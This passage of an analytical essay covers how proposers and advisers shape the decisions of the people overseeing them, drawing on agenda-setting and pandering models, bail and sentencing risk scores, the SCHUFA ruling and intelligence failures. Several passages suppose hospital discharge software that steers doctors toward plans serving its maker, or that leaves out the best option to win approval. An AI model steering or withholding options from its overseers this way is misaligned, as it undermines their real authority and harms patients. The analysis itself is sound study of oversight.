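The worse the present state is, the further a proposal can depart from what voters want and still pass. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The condition of the old bridge should not affect the ideal size of the new one, but voters with a terrible bridge will approve a far more extravagant replacement. In Oregon, the school budget that a district could set without a vote depended on its finances in 1916. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a low 1916 figure would spend more on schools sixty years later, because a "no" vote would hurt them more.

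Romer and Rosenthal argued that "zero-base" budgeting, which Congress was then considering as a way to control government agencies, could strengthen some of them instead. Under that system, a programme's funding would drop to zero unless legislators renewed it. Agencies behind programmes that nobody wanted to lose could gain power, because the legislators' only alternative would be to let the funding end.

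The same could be true of a rule that nothing happens until a human approves it, even though the rule sounds strict. If a patient can't go home without an approved plan and her bed is needed by noon, the doctor will find it hard to refuse the plan. Refusing was even harder for the people overseeing the drone.

A longer menu doesn't necessarily help. If the proposer offers 8, 8.5 and 9, the overseer will choose 8. The overseer may feel more in control than with a single take-it-or-leave-it offer of 8, but the outcome is the same. A rival proposer, such as a second system built by people with different aims, would help because each would have to offer something closer to 5 to beat the other.

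The model applies to software only if some person or organization wants the 9. A company that earns a fee for every follow-up appointment might tune its product to recommend more of them, and a hospital that fears penalties for readmissions might do something similar. The proposer also has to know roughly what the overseer will accept, and thousands of past approvals and refusals would be a good guide to that. This isn't evidence that discharge software works this way, but it does mean that a doctor who makes sensible choices and keeps the right to refuse can still end up with plans that mostly serve someone else.

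### Who has the information

The overseer in Romer and Rosenthal's model knows about 5 and would ask for it if the rules allowed. In practice, a doctor may be free to edit any plan but not know that a better one exists. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole studied this problem in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), where they distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Real authority often depends on who has the relevant information.

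Their model has a principal, such as a manager, and an agent who works for her. Both can put effort into learning how good various projects are. Some projects are disastrous, so someone who knows nothing about them would rather choose none than pick one at random. If the principal learns the facts, she chooses the project she likes best. If only the agent learns them, the principal accepts the agent's proposal, as long as their interests are similar enough. She has formal authority in both cases, but in the second the agent has real authority.

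As a rough illustration, suppose a doctor has time to investigate 30% of her cases properly, and her software finds a good plan in 90% of all cases. The software's proposal then decides 63% of all cases (0.7 × 0.9). Whether that is bad for her depends on how closely its aims match hers. If its plan matches the one she would have chosen 80% of the time, she gets her preferred plan in about 80% of all cases, compared with 30% if she had to find every plan herself, so she is much better off despite losing most of the real authority. If the plans match only 20% of the time, she gets her preferred plan in about 43% of all cases and approves a plan she would not have chosen in about half.

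On this account, a law that gives the doctor the final say protects her formal authority, but she needs time and information to have real authority. A hospital that doubles her caseload shifts real authority to the software, even if the hospital's policy stays the same. In the model, a principal who checks everything also discourages the agent, who puts less effort into finding good projects because he expects to be overruled. Similarly, the staff who maintain the software might stop improving plans that doctors always rewrite.

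### Recommending what will get a yes

An adviser with almost the same aims as the decision-maker can still have a reason to leave out the best option. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) analyses an adviser who knows how good each project is and agrees with the decision-maker about which is better. They differ only over whether to reject every project and do something else, because the adviser doesn't take the value of that alternative into account. One example in Che and colleagues' 2011 slides on the paper is a shopper who has read product reviews and a seller who knows the products better. The seller may be happy to help her find the right product, but would rather she bought something than nothing.

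Che and colleagues show that an adviser will "pander" when the decision-maker has a moderately attractive alternative to the adviser's projects. The adviser leans towards projects that look good when he recommends them, even if a different project would be better for both him and the decision-maker.

In a simple example, a standard plan is worth either 5 or 10 to the patient, with equal probability. An unusual plan has an 80% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 14. The doctor can also reject both and keep the patient in hospital, which is worth 9. The adviser knows the true values of both plans, but the doctor knows only the odds.

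An honest adviser would recommend the standard plan only when it was worth 10, because otherwise the unusual plan is better. The doctor would therefore always accept that recommendation. The adviser would recommend the unusual plan both when it was excellent and when it was only slightly better than a poor standard plan, so it would be worth about 8.7 on average when he recommended it. That is less than 9, so the doctor would turn it down every time, even when it was worth 14.

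The adviser gets nothing if the doctor refuses, so honesty is no longer his best strategy. When the standard plan is worth 5 and the unusual one 6, he does better to recommend the standard plan. If he sometimes does this, his recommendations of the unusual plan become more believable, because fewer of them are for mediocre plans. In the stable outcome, he recommends the standard plan in one sixth of those cases, and the doctor accepts a recommendation of the unusual plan five times out of six.

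Before any recommendation, the unusual plan is worth slightly more on average (7.6, compared with 7.5). It loses out because a recommendation for it is weaker evidence. This is an example of Che and colleagues' finding that a project with a lower expected value can look like the better one once an adviser has recommended it.

A developer could create this kind of adviser without meaning to. If the developer judges discharge software by how often doctors accept its plans, a doctor's refusal counts as a failure even when the doctor was right to refuse. A home visit that many doctors would question then has to be much better than a dose change for the software to recommend it. Doctors would see a series of sensible, familiar plans and might reasonably conclude that the software ranks plans as they would.

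In an earlier version of the paper, Dessein, Che and Kartik found that a project becomes more acceptable when the adviser compares it with stronger alternatives, because beating a good rival is better evidence than beating a poor one. An adviser with a good but unfamiliar plan therefore has a reason to present it beside the best of the other plans. The doctor would then see a strong alternative instead of a decoy, and so have a better set of options.

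## How risk scores change what decision-makers weigh

Software can change which option a person picks by attaching a risk score to the case, even when it still shows every option. American courts have long used such scores to help decide who should wait for trial in jail and how long sentences should be, and researchers have studied in some detail how judges respond to them.

### Building a score

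To build a score, designers choose an outcome to predict, fit a statistical model to past records and divide the results into bands. The designers or the officials who adopt the score then usually attach a suggested response to each band. Kentucky's bail score is a good example because its full method is public.

After an arrest, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can leave jail before trial. Often the judge requires money, and defendants who can't raise it stay in jail. From March 2011 to mid-2013, Kentucky scored defendants on their risk of "pretrial misconduct", meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. The state's pretrial service had fitted a model to its own records and turned it into twelve yes-or-no questions. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, lists them in full. A new charge while another case was pending added seven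 points. An earlier failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour charge added two, as did having no verified local address, and having no verified means of support added one.

A defendant with all four of these scored 12. A history of drug or alcohol abuse added two points, which moved the defendant from the moderate-risk band (6 to 13) to the high-risk band (14 to 24). Judges made their decisions within a few minutes and heard only the band, over the phone, so they could not tell whether a high-risk defendant had scored 14 or 24.

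In June 2011, a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without requiring money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) shows how much depended on the cutoff between moderate and high risk. About 90% of cases fell in the two lower bands, but judges had been releasing only 32% without money bail. A cutoff that matched their existing practice would have been 4 points, but the legislature wanted fewer people in jail and set it at 14. A cutoff of 2 points, based on the same predictions, would have pushed judges to release fewer defendants without money bail.

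The choice of outcome also meant that a defendant who forgets appointments could get the same score as one who is likely to rob somebody, although they need very different responses. The only response the law attached to the score bands was release without money bail. It did not include reminder calls the day before an appointment.

### Reminding people to come to court

Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2017) argue in *Interventions over Predictions* that the debate about risk scores has focused too much on accuracy and bias and too little on what the scores are for. A standard model finds facts that correlate with an outcome, and its designers don't need to know the reason for the correlation. Past missed court dates predict future ones whether the person forgot, couldn't afford the bus or ran away. A score built from fixed facts such as age and criminal record can help decision-makers choose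 whom not to release, but it gives them little idea of what would lower the risk.

Barabas and colleagues describe the earliest risk assessments, from the 1920s, as attempts by professionals to find suitable treatment. From the 1970s, statistical tools that relied mostly on criminal history replaced them. Later tools added "needs" such as unemployment and drug use, which predicted reoffending less well but were things officials could try to change. Even these tools rest on correlations. If defendants without jobs miss court more often, finding them jobs may not help, because an illness could be causing both problems. Barabas and colleagues want courts to use data to look for causes, and to treat risk as something they can change. They also warn that jail can weaken family ties and job prospects, so jailing someone because of a high score may make the predicted outcome more likely.

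However, finding causes is much harder than predicting. Each measure a court might try usually needs its own experiment, or existing records that happen to allow a fair comparison, and judges must keep deciding cases in the meantime. Predictions can also help direct assistance. For example, a court with two social workers could send them to the people most likely to miss their hearings. The argument for studying causes is most persuasive where a cheap remedy exists and judges wouldn't think of it from seeing the score.

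Missed court dates are such a case. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, studied people in New York City who had received a summons for a minor offence such as drinking in public. Normally, about 40% missed their court date, and a court then issued a warrant for their arrest. The old summons form put the court date at the bottom, under details such as the defendant's height and hair colour, and mentioned the warrant only on the back.

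The researchers helped the city redesign the form, with the date and place at the top and the warning on the front. Police officers switched to the new form when they used up their old pads or a supervisor handed out new ones, so the researchers could compare the last people to get the old form from each officer with the first to get the new one. Missed appearances fell by 6.2 percentage points, from 47%.

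They then ran a randomised trial with 23,243 people who had given the police a phone number. Of those who received no texts, 37.9% missed court. Three texts in the week before the hearing cut that by 8 percentage points on average, and by 9.9 points when the texts mentioned the warrant and encouraged people to plan the trip. Fishbane and colleagues estimate that the form and the texts together prevented at least 30,000 warrants in three years.

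Reminders are among the nudges for which Maier's team found no average effect after correcting for missing studies. This trial was large and its main analyses were registered in advance, so it is much less exposed to that problem. A bigger limitation is that defendants in these cases hardly ever faced jail before trial, so the trial doesn't show that a text message could replace detention for someone facing a serious charge. A text would also do little to stop someone who was planning to flee. Only about 11% of defendants gave a phone number, and they were already somewhat more likely to turn up to court.

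Many people who miss court evidently do so by mistake. In the researchers' surveys, members of the public assumed that missing court was more deliberate than missing a medical appointment, while prosecutors, judges and other professionals were less likely to think so. A court record that codes every absence as "failure to appear" doesn't show which absences were deliberate, because it has no field for the reason.

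The scores also leave out other kinds of help. Shameka Parrish-Wright, who managed the Bail Project's work in Kentucky, told The Intercept (2020) that her homeless clients came back to court when the organisation helped them. "The algorithm wouldn't tell you that," she said. The 2011 checklist added two points if a person had no verified address, whether or not anyone was helping them.

### Giving risk more weight

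Deciding whether to release a defendant involves estimating the risk and then weighing it against other things, such as the defendant's liberty, job and family. Supporters of risk scores generally assume that a score improves the estimate without changing how decision-makers weigh it. Green and Chen (2020) tested that assumption in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*.

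It is hard to test whether risk scores change what decision-makers weigh, because a person who detains more defendants after seeing a score may believe they are more dangerous, or may have become less willing to accept the same danger. Asking decision-makers to estimate risk would make all of them think about it, including those who saw no score, so Green and Chen used separate groups. Some participants estimated the risk for 40 people each, and others made decisions about 30 people each. In both groups, only some participants saw a score. The researchers could then check whether seeing a score changed decisions about cases that the people making estimates considered, on average, equally risky.

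The researchers recruited 2,685 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed the 2,140 who finished and passed the checks. Of these, 1,040 considered whether to release or detain defendants. The other 1,100 considered applications for government home-improvement loans, which are meant to help people on low incomes. The profiles came from records of real defendants and borrowers. The risk score was a percentage and came with no advice about what to do.

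People who saw the score made more accurate estimates in both settings. They also made different decisions about cases with the same estimated risk, according to the model that Green and Chen fitted to the results:

| Decision | Estimated risk | Chance without a score | Chance with a score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detain the defendant | 30% | 28% | 22% |
| Detain the defendant | 60% | 70% | 79% |
| Refuse the loan | 30% | 9% | 19% |
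| Refuse the loan | 50% | 24% | 46% |

In the loan cases, the score made people more cautious at practically every level of risk. It also lowered their average risk estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. Green and Chen ran a simulation and found that the refusal rate would have fallen from 22.2% to 14.9% if the score had changed only the estimates. With the change in how people weighed risk included, the rate rose slightly, to 23.2%.

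The bail results were more mixed than the paper's warnings might suggest. Decision-makers gave risk more weight, which helped defendants who seemed safe and hurt those who seemed dangerous. In the simulation, this shift cut detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, so the gap between their detention rates grew from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

The participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen a score were, if anything, less likely to say that decisions should depend on risk. One plausible explanation for the shift is that a score quantifies the danger of releasing someone but not the harm of detaining them. A judge who sees "40% risk" sees no matching estimate of the chance that the defendant will lose his job if he spends three weeks in jail.

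The design's weak point is its assumption that the people making decisions perceived the same risk as the people making estimates. Someone who has to type in a percentage may copy the score, while someone deciding on a loan may glance at it and go with a first impression. The deciders would then have had a higher risk in mind than the researchers thought, and would look more cautious than they were. This could explain much of the loan result, but it fits the bail result less well, because people there detained fewer defendants when they saw the score. Green and Chen consider their measure a reasonable proxy and accept that online workers aren't judges.

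### Cover for lenient judges

Kentucky provides evidence about how real judges respond to a recommendation. States often introduce a recommendation and a risk score together, which makes their effects hard to separate. Kentucky's judges, however, could already hear the risk band before June 2011, and the state calculated it the same way afterwards, so the main change was the recommendation.

Albright examined about 131,000 cases. After the law took effect, the rate of release without money bail rose from 31% by 15 percentage points for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. It didn't rise in the same way for high-risk defendants.

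Albright also compared defendants who scored 13 points with those who scored 14, since the two groups are very similar but fall on either side of a cutoff. Before the law, defendants just below the cutoff were 6.5 percentage points more likely to be granted release without money bail, partly because they were labelled "moderate" risk. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is large, since only 16% of defendants just above the cutoff were granted release without money bail. Some judges may not have asked about the risk bands until the law made them part of every call. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in these borderline cases.

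The recommendation contained no new information about risk for a judge who already knew the band. Albright's explanation is blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake. If a judge jails someone who would have behaved perfectly well, nobody ever finds out. In her model, a judge requires money bail when:

chance of misconduct × blame for it > chance of detention × cost to the judge of detaining someone

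Suppose a defendant has a 20% chance of misconduct if released, and the judge rates the blame for that misconduct at 10. Requiring money bail carries a 50% chance that the defendant stays in jail, which the judge rates at 3. Multiplying each rating by its probability gives 2 for release and 1.5 for bail, so the judge requires bail. If the judge can say that the release followed the state's recommendation, the blame might fall to 7. The figure for release is then 1.4, so the judge releases the defendant without bail, even though the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

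The data fit this account but don't prove it, because nobody measured blame. Judges who departed from the recommendation also had to give a reason. A couple of words were enough, but even smaller obstacles can keep people from departing from a default. Some judges may have followed the recommendation because they thought a law deserved respect. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2025) raises a related possibility, that scores lend legitimacy to the officials who use them.

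A risk score's effect on a decision depends heavily on the recommendation attached to it. Albright cites a study of US immigration detention in which Hausman found that release rates fell by half after the agency removed release recommendations from its software, although the agency changed the predictions at the same time.

The effect on who left jail in Kentucky was much smaller. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose only from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendations. Part of the difference from Albright's figures is that many defendants pay money bail, so dropping the requirement saves them money but doesn't change whether they get out. The rest is due to judges rejecting the recommendations. Albright also found that judges departed from the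 lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

### What Virginia's judges cared about

In the early 2000s, Virginia introduced a risk score for nonviolent felonies to keep low-risk offenders out of prison, though judges could ignore it. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the score changed sentences but did not reduce imprisonment or detectably improve public safety.

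In a 2019 working paper, Stevenson and Doleac found that offenders who scored just low enough for a recommendation against prison were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter, so judges did pay attention to the score. But fewer than half of the people with that recommendation avoided being locked up, and total imprisonment stayed the same because those with higher scores got longer sentences. Judges also seemed to use the score less over time.

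The risk score and judges treated youth in opposite ways. Young people reoffend more, so the score counted youth heavily against them. The Equal Justice Initiative notes that being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous spells in prison or jail added only 9. Judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy, because they consider a 19-year-old less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing.

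Judges followed the risk score's recommendations only in part. After the score was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated, relative to older defendants. Had judges followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points. Whether they were resisting a useful tool or protecting a principle depends on the purpose of sentencing, which a prediction of reoffending can't determine. Judges can depart from the score for reasons other than prediction, so a researcher who counts every departure as an error will overestimate how badly they predict.

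Some judges had simpler reasons to depart from the score. For *Judging Risk*, the law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan studied Virginia's sentencing data and surveyed its judges. In 2016, 42% of the offenders whom the score rated low-risk got an alternative to prison or jail, and the rate varied hugely between judges. One judge, explaining why he or she paid little attention to the worksheets, added, "I also don't go to psychics." Most of the judges surveyed said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to imprisonment, and judges used alternatives more where treatment services were available. Changing the options the tool presented would not have fixed this shortage, since a recommendation for drug treatment is of little use in a county that has none.

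### A randomised trial and a faulty score

In a rare randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score that adds up points for nine facts about a defendant, only in randomly chosen cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Kosuke Imai and colleagues, found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. It also found hints that the score led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom it rated as risky. A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues, found that recommendations based on the score didn't make decisions about cash bail more accurate. A trial in one county could easily have missed a modest effect, but this one doesn't support the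 idea that a good score reliably improves a judge's choices.

A study of child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, was more encouraging about people's ability to notice mistakes. Staff there answer calls about suspected abuse and neglect, and decide which reports to investigate. The county gave them a score based on its records about the family, but a technical fault sometimes made the software display the wrong one. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, used the fault as a natural experiment. The staff's decisions moved closer to the scores after the system arrived, but staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

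The call screeners in Allegheny County didn't know about the fault that made some scores wrong, but they had information of their own because they had just spoken to the caller. If they had been required to follow the scores, some of the errors would have led to wrong decisions. In the photo-labelling experiments, by contrast, people did better when they had to choose from the software's shortlist, probably because they had little other information.

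Staff who catch a bad score still face the same choice of whether to investigate. A family that mainly needs childcare or help with the rent may get neither, whether the score was right initially or staff corrected it.

### Why laboratory and court results differ

Green and Chen found a clear change in how people weighed risk, while court studies have found effects that were small, faded over time or were surprisingly lenient. Some of the difference comes from what researchers can measure. Court records contain judges' decisions but not their own estimates of risk, so researchers mostly can't tell from field studies whether judges weighed risk differently or just estimated it differently. A score could therefore change how judges weigh risk without any of these studies detecting it.

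Judges also bring more to the decision than online workers do. They have habits, beliefs about punishment, a reputation and often an election to win. They may dislike the tool or barely know about it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), by Dasha Pruss, examines judges' resistance to one such instrument. Mechanical Turk workers have no established practice to defend, and the score is one of the few pieces of information they see.

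The form of the advice also differed between the laboratory and the courts. Laboratory participants saw only a percentage, while Kentucky's judges heard a risk band and the legislature's recommendation, which was lenient for nine in ten defendants. Virginia had a separate score for sex offenders, and the recommendations based on it could only lengthen sentences, yet Stevenson and Doleac found that sentences for this group fell overall. They suspect that a low score gave judges political protection, which laboratory participants don't need.

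Risk scores can also influence professionals. Green and Chen describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk score made them more likely to jail a poor defendant and less likely to jail a well-off one. The widening of the racial gap in the laboratory has parallels in Kentucky and in the Virginia courts that used the score most. The laboratory result is best taken as a tendency that a judge's other motives can strengthen, cancel or reverse.

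### The habits a score replaces

Judges without risk scores also make predictions, but less openly. McKay reports that in August 2018 a Kentucky judge set bail at $7,500 for Keith White, whom police had arrested on drug, traffic and gun charges. White couldn't pay and spent 83 days in jail before his trial. "Pay or stay" also offers few options, and it sorts defendants by whether they have the money. Albright cites evidence that judges become harsher after police arrest an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime, which is hard to defend on any theory of bail.

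Supporters of risk scores can cite an estimate by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, reported by Albright, that letting an algorithm make bail decisions could cut the number of people in jail by 42% with no increase in crime. The estimate assumes that judges don't interfere with the algorithm's decisions, an arrangement no court has adopted. It may also be too high, because the results from Virginia suggest that judges were pursuing other aims in some of the decisions that looked like errors.

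The better argument for scores is that people can inspect them. Anyone can read Kentucky's checklist, see that a missing address adds two points, and campaign to have that item removed, which they can't do with a judge's hunch about people who sleep rough. A legislature can also lower the cutoff from 14 to 10 and debate the change in public. This advantage disappears when the formula is secret. Barabas and colleagues point out that defendants usually learn their final score but have no right to see the calculation or the data behind it.

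### When the score counts as the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether a company that only supplies a score has made a decision. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

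The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court disagreed, holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

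The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could demand an explanation from the lender, which didn't know how the score worked, but not from the company that did. Under the ruling, a firm may still use credit scores if the decision is necessary for a contract, if a national law with proper safeguards allows it, or if the person has explicitly agreed.

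Under the SCHUFA ruling, the law on automated decisions still covers a score when the person who signs the decision nearly always follows it. Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that people mostly can't do the checking that such oversight policies expect of them, and that their presence can make a bad algorithm look acceptable.

It is still unclear how much reliance is too much. The ruling was about loans, so it is also unclear how far it applies to hospitals or courts. Agreement rates are an imperfect test for lenders, as they were for the hospital's doctors.

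Applicants who get an explanation may learn what would raise their score. Ji observes that this kind of remedy usually begins after someone has chosen what the score should predict. The applicant can find out how to look less likely to default on this loan, but the lender has no duty to consider whether a smaller loan or a longer repayment period would have suited them both.

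## What intelligence failures show about unconsidered alternatives

A lender that never considers a smaller loan usually leaves no record of the omission. Intelligence failures are better documented because governments often respond by appointing inquiries that can read secret files and question the people involved. The inquiries mostly concern missing hypotheses about what is going on, but a missing hypothesis can also rule out actions, since people don't prepare for an attack they think won't happen. The ministers and commanders in these cases had the authority to decide but relied on other people to tell them what was possible, much as an overseer relies on a decision-support system.

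### A war Egypt could not win

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on Yom Kippur, 6 October 1973. The Agranat Commission (1974), Israel's official inquiry, found that neither the army's supreme command nor the political leaders had expected a full-scale war until early that morning. Even then, they thought it would start at six in the evening. The commission placed most of the responsibility on the director of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, and his principal assistant.

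Israeli military intelligence had relied on an assumption that became known as "the concept". According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission*, the assumption was that Egypt would attack only if it had the air power to take on the Israeli Air Force, and that Syria would attack only if Egypt did. Egypt had not improved its air force, so neither country seemed likely to attack. Shalom (2024) recounts that in April 1973 Zeira told the government that Egypt knew it was the weaker side and was very unlikely to open fire in May. He was right about May, which probably made the assumption look sounder.

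The missing hypothesis was that Egypt might start a war without expecting to win it. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (2010) explains that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, didn't think he needed a massive military victory. He needed only to fight well enough to convince Israel that things could not stay as they were, and to bring in the United States as a broker. Egypt's weakness in the air was a good reason to doubt that it would try to defeat Israel outright, but it was weak evidence about whether Egypt would fight a limited war.

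Several people could have raised this possibility. According to Brookings' *Enigma*, King Hussein of Jordan told the Israelis at a secret meeting before the war that Egypt and Syria found the status quo untenable, which is close to Sadat's actual motive. On 1 and 3 October, a lieutenant who tracked Egyptian forces for Israel's Southern Command gave his superior documents that pointed to preparations for war. The day before the attack, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria in military intelligence's research division thought war was certain or highly likely.

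By then the analysts were considering the alternative, but ministers and commanders received a single official estimate with no indication that most of the specialists disagreed with it. Review within military intelligence was unlikely to correct the estimate, because the senior officers who judged the warnings were the ones who believed most firmly in the concept.

Some writers think this account is too hard on the analysts. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* argues that people always have to choose between alternatives, and that flexible working assumptions are natural even though some turn out to be wrong. Egypt and Syria also worked hard to deceive Israel, although Brookings' *The fog of certainty* concludes that Israel had enough information to see the attack coming. An intelligence agency needs some view of when a weaker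 enemy will fight. But only a stronger Egyptian air force could easily count as evidence against the view Israel's analysts held, so they gave troop movements and a king's warnings much less weight than they should have.

### Weapons that Iraq no longer had

In October 2002, five months before the invasion of Iraq, the American intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had restarted its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons, and probably had a stockpile of chemical weapons, possibly as large as 500 metric tons. After the invasion, investigators found no substantial stockpiles and no sign that Iraq had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme after 1991. President George W. Bush appointed the WMD Commission to find out what had gone wrong, and its 2005 report includes a long chapter on Iraq, the *Case Study*.

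The commission found that analysts had not even considered whether Saddam Hussein had abandoned his weapons. He had destroyed his stocks after the 1991 Gulf War because he wanted relief from sanctions. But he did not want everyone to know this, and he went on obstructing inspectors so that he would look strong to Iran and to his own people.

The analysts' initial belief that Iraq had weapons was reasonable, because Iraq had used chemical weapons before and, after the Gulf War, American agencies had discovered that its nuclear programme was far more advanced than they had thought. According to the commission, this belief gradually hardened until analysts were demanding proof that Iraq did not have weapons. The CIA's nuclear analysts said that only specific information from a reliable and very well-placed human source could have convinced them that the programme had not restarted.

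Once the analysts held this belief, they could interpret almost any evidence as consistent with it. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which most of the agencies thought were for enriching uranium. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as tubes for rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said they were for rockets, analysts dismissed this as a "cover story". They also didn't treat years of failed searches for biological weapons units as evidence that the units didn't exist. According to a CIA memo that Jervis quotes, the failed searches "indicate they are well hidden".

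The way the agencies collected information also misled analysts. Between 2001 and 2002, the United States more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected Iraqi weapons sites. Analysts didn't know how much the coverage had grown, so they took some of the extra activity in the pictures as a sign that Iraq was doing more.

One mistaken conclusion also led to another. Some chemical weapons analysts had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Then an informant code-named Curveball gave detailed but invented reports of mobile biological laboratories. The analysts changed direction, reasoning that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Jervis defends this reasoning up to a point, since several uncertain reports can together make a conclusion more likely. But he criticises the analysts for not making clear, perhaps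 even to themselves, how much one judgement depended on another.

### Why the doubts did not add up

Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, had already given the agencies a large part of the missing hypothesis. After defecting in 1995, he told interviewers that Iraq had destroyed its old chemical and biological material and that the programmes were moribund. The public heard instead that he had said the programmes were continuing. Jervis could not explain who spread the false version or why the agencies had paid so little attention to what Kamel had actually said.

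Some government agencies also dissented. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme, and the bureau's head, Carl Ford, later said he had raised this with senior officials before the invasion, according to the Arms Control Association. The Department of Energy's experts did not think the tubes were for enriching uranium. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq intended to use its small drones for chemical or biological attacks. Each objection dealt with one part of the case. Together they might have suggested that Iraq had disarmed, but the estimate never presented that as a possibility to test.

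The estimate's wording hid some of the disagreement between the agencies. The CIA said that without the tubes, it would not have concluded that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but reached the same conclusion from Iraq's other activities. The phrase "most agencies believe" made this look like ordinary agreement, although each side had rejected an important part of the other's argument.

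An estimate like this normally took several months. A senator requested this one on 9 September and wanted it within three weeks, so the agencies held one long meeting instead of several rounds of discussion. The commission concluded that the rush had not substantially changed the result. Managers may have done more harm. Analysts in the CIA's weapons centre described managers who rewarded judgements that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. In a 2004 survey, 17% of the centre's analysts said some managers made it difficult to publish opposing views. The figure for the CIA's whole analysis directorate was 23%, so the problem was not confined to people working on Iraq.

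UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no active weapons programmes. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, finds it puzzling that neither American nor British intelligence reconsidered its estimates in the last month before the war. He suspects that American intelligence officers realised the war would go ahead whatever they wrote and stopped examining the evidence seriously, but admits this is conjecture.

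The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed any analytical judgement, though many people blame such pressure for the whole failure. Jervis largely agrees with the commission, partly because intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes. But he thinks the political atmosphere encouraged too much certainty and made it harder to question the accepted view.

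Senior officials saw even less of the doubt than the analysts did. The President's Daily Brief consisted of short articles with attention-grabbing headlines, and a series of articles based on one source could look like repeated confirmation. The full estimate stated that the agencies knew less about Iraq's nuclear programme than they had before the Gulf War, but only on page 13, after two statements that Iraq was rebuilding the programme.

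The commission doubted that considering the missing hypothesis would have changed the conclusion, and Jervis thinks that even good analysts should have judged that Iraq was probably pursuing these weapons, though with much less certainty. Few people would have believed the truth if it had been reported before the war. Iraqi scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and were afraid of how he would react.

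Considering even an unlikely hypothesis can help people work out what to look for. If Iraq was enriching uranium, it should have been trying to buy other centrifuge parts as well as tubes. Jervis points out that the agencies had no evidence of such attempts but missed the significance of this. An analyst who was seriously comparing the two explanations would have had a better reason to notice it.

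### An option that few expected the president to choose

A different problem arises when officials offer a leader an option they don't want him to choose. This may have happened in the winter of 2019–20, when American officials reportedly gave President Donald Trump several possible responses to an attack by an Iranian-backed militia in Iraq. One was to kill General Qassem Soleimani, who led the Quds Force, an elite branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

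A New York Times report republished by Firstpost said that senior military officials regarded killing Soleimani as the most extreme option and didn't expect Trump to choose it. It also said that Pentagon officials had often offered presidents improbable options to make others look more acceptable. Trump rejected the Soleimani option on 28 December and chose airstrikes on the militia instead. A few days later, he watched television pictures of an attack on the American embassy in Baghdad and changed his mind, and American forces killed Soleimani in early January. The Week quotes the Times as saying that officials had "tacked on" the option mainly to make the others seem reasonable, and that they were "stunned" when Trump chose it.

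The Day's *National security advisers didn't expect Trump to order attack on Soleimani* (2020) partly supports this account. A senior official told its reporters that a briefing slide had listed Soleimani among several possible next steps and that Trump's choice was unexpected. But the official did not describe the option as a decoy, and said Iran hawks among Trump's advisers had encouraged the decision.

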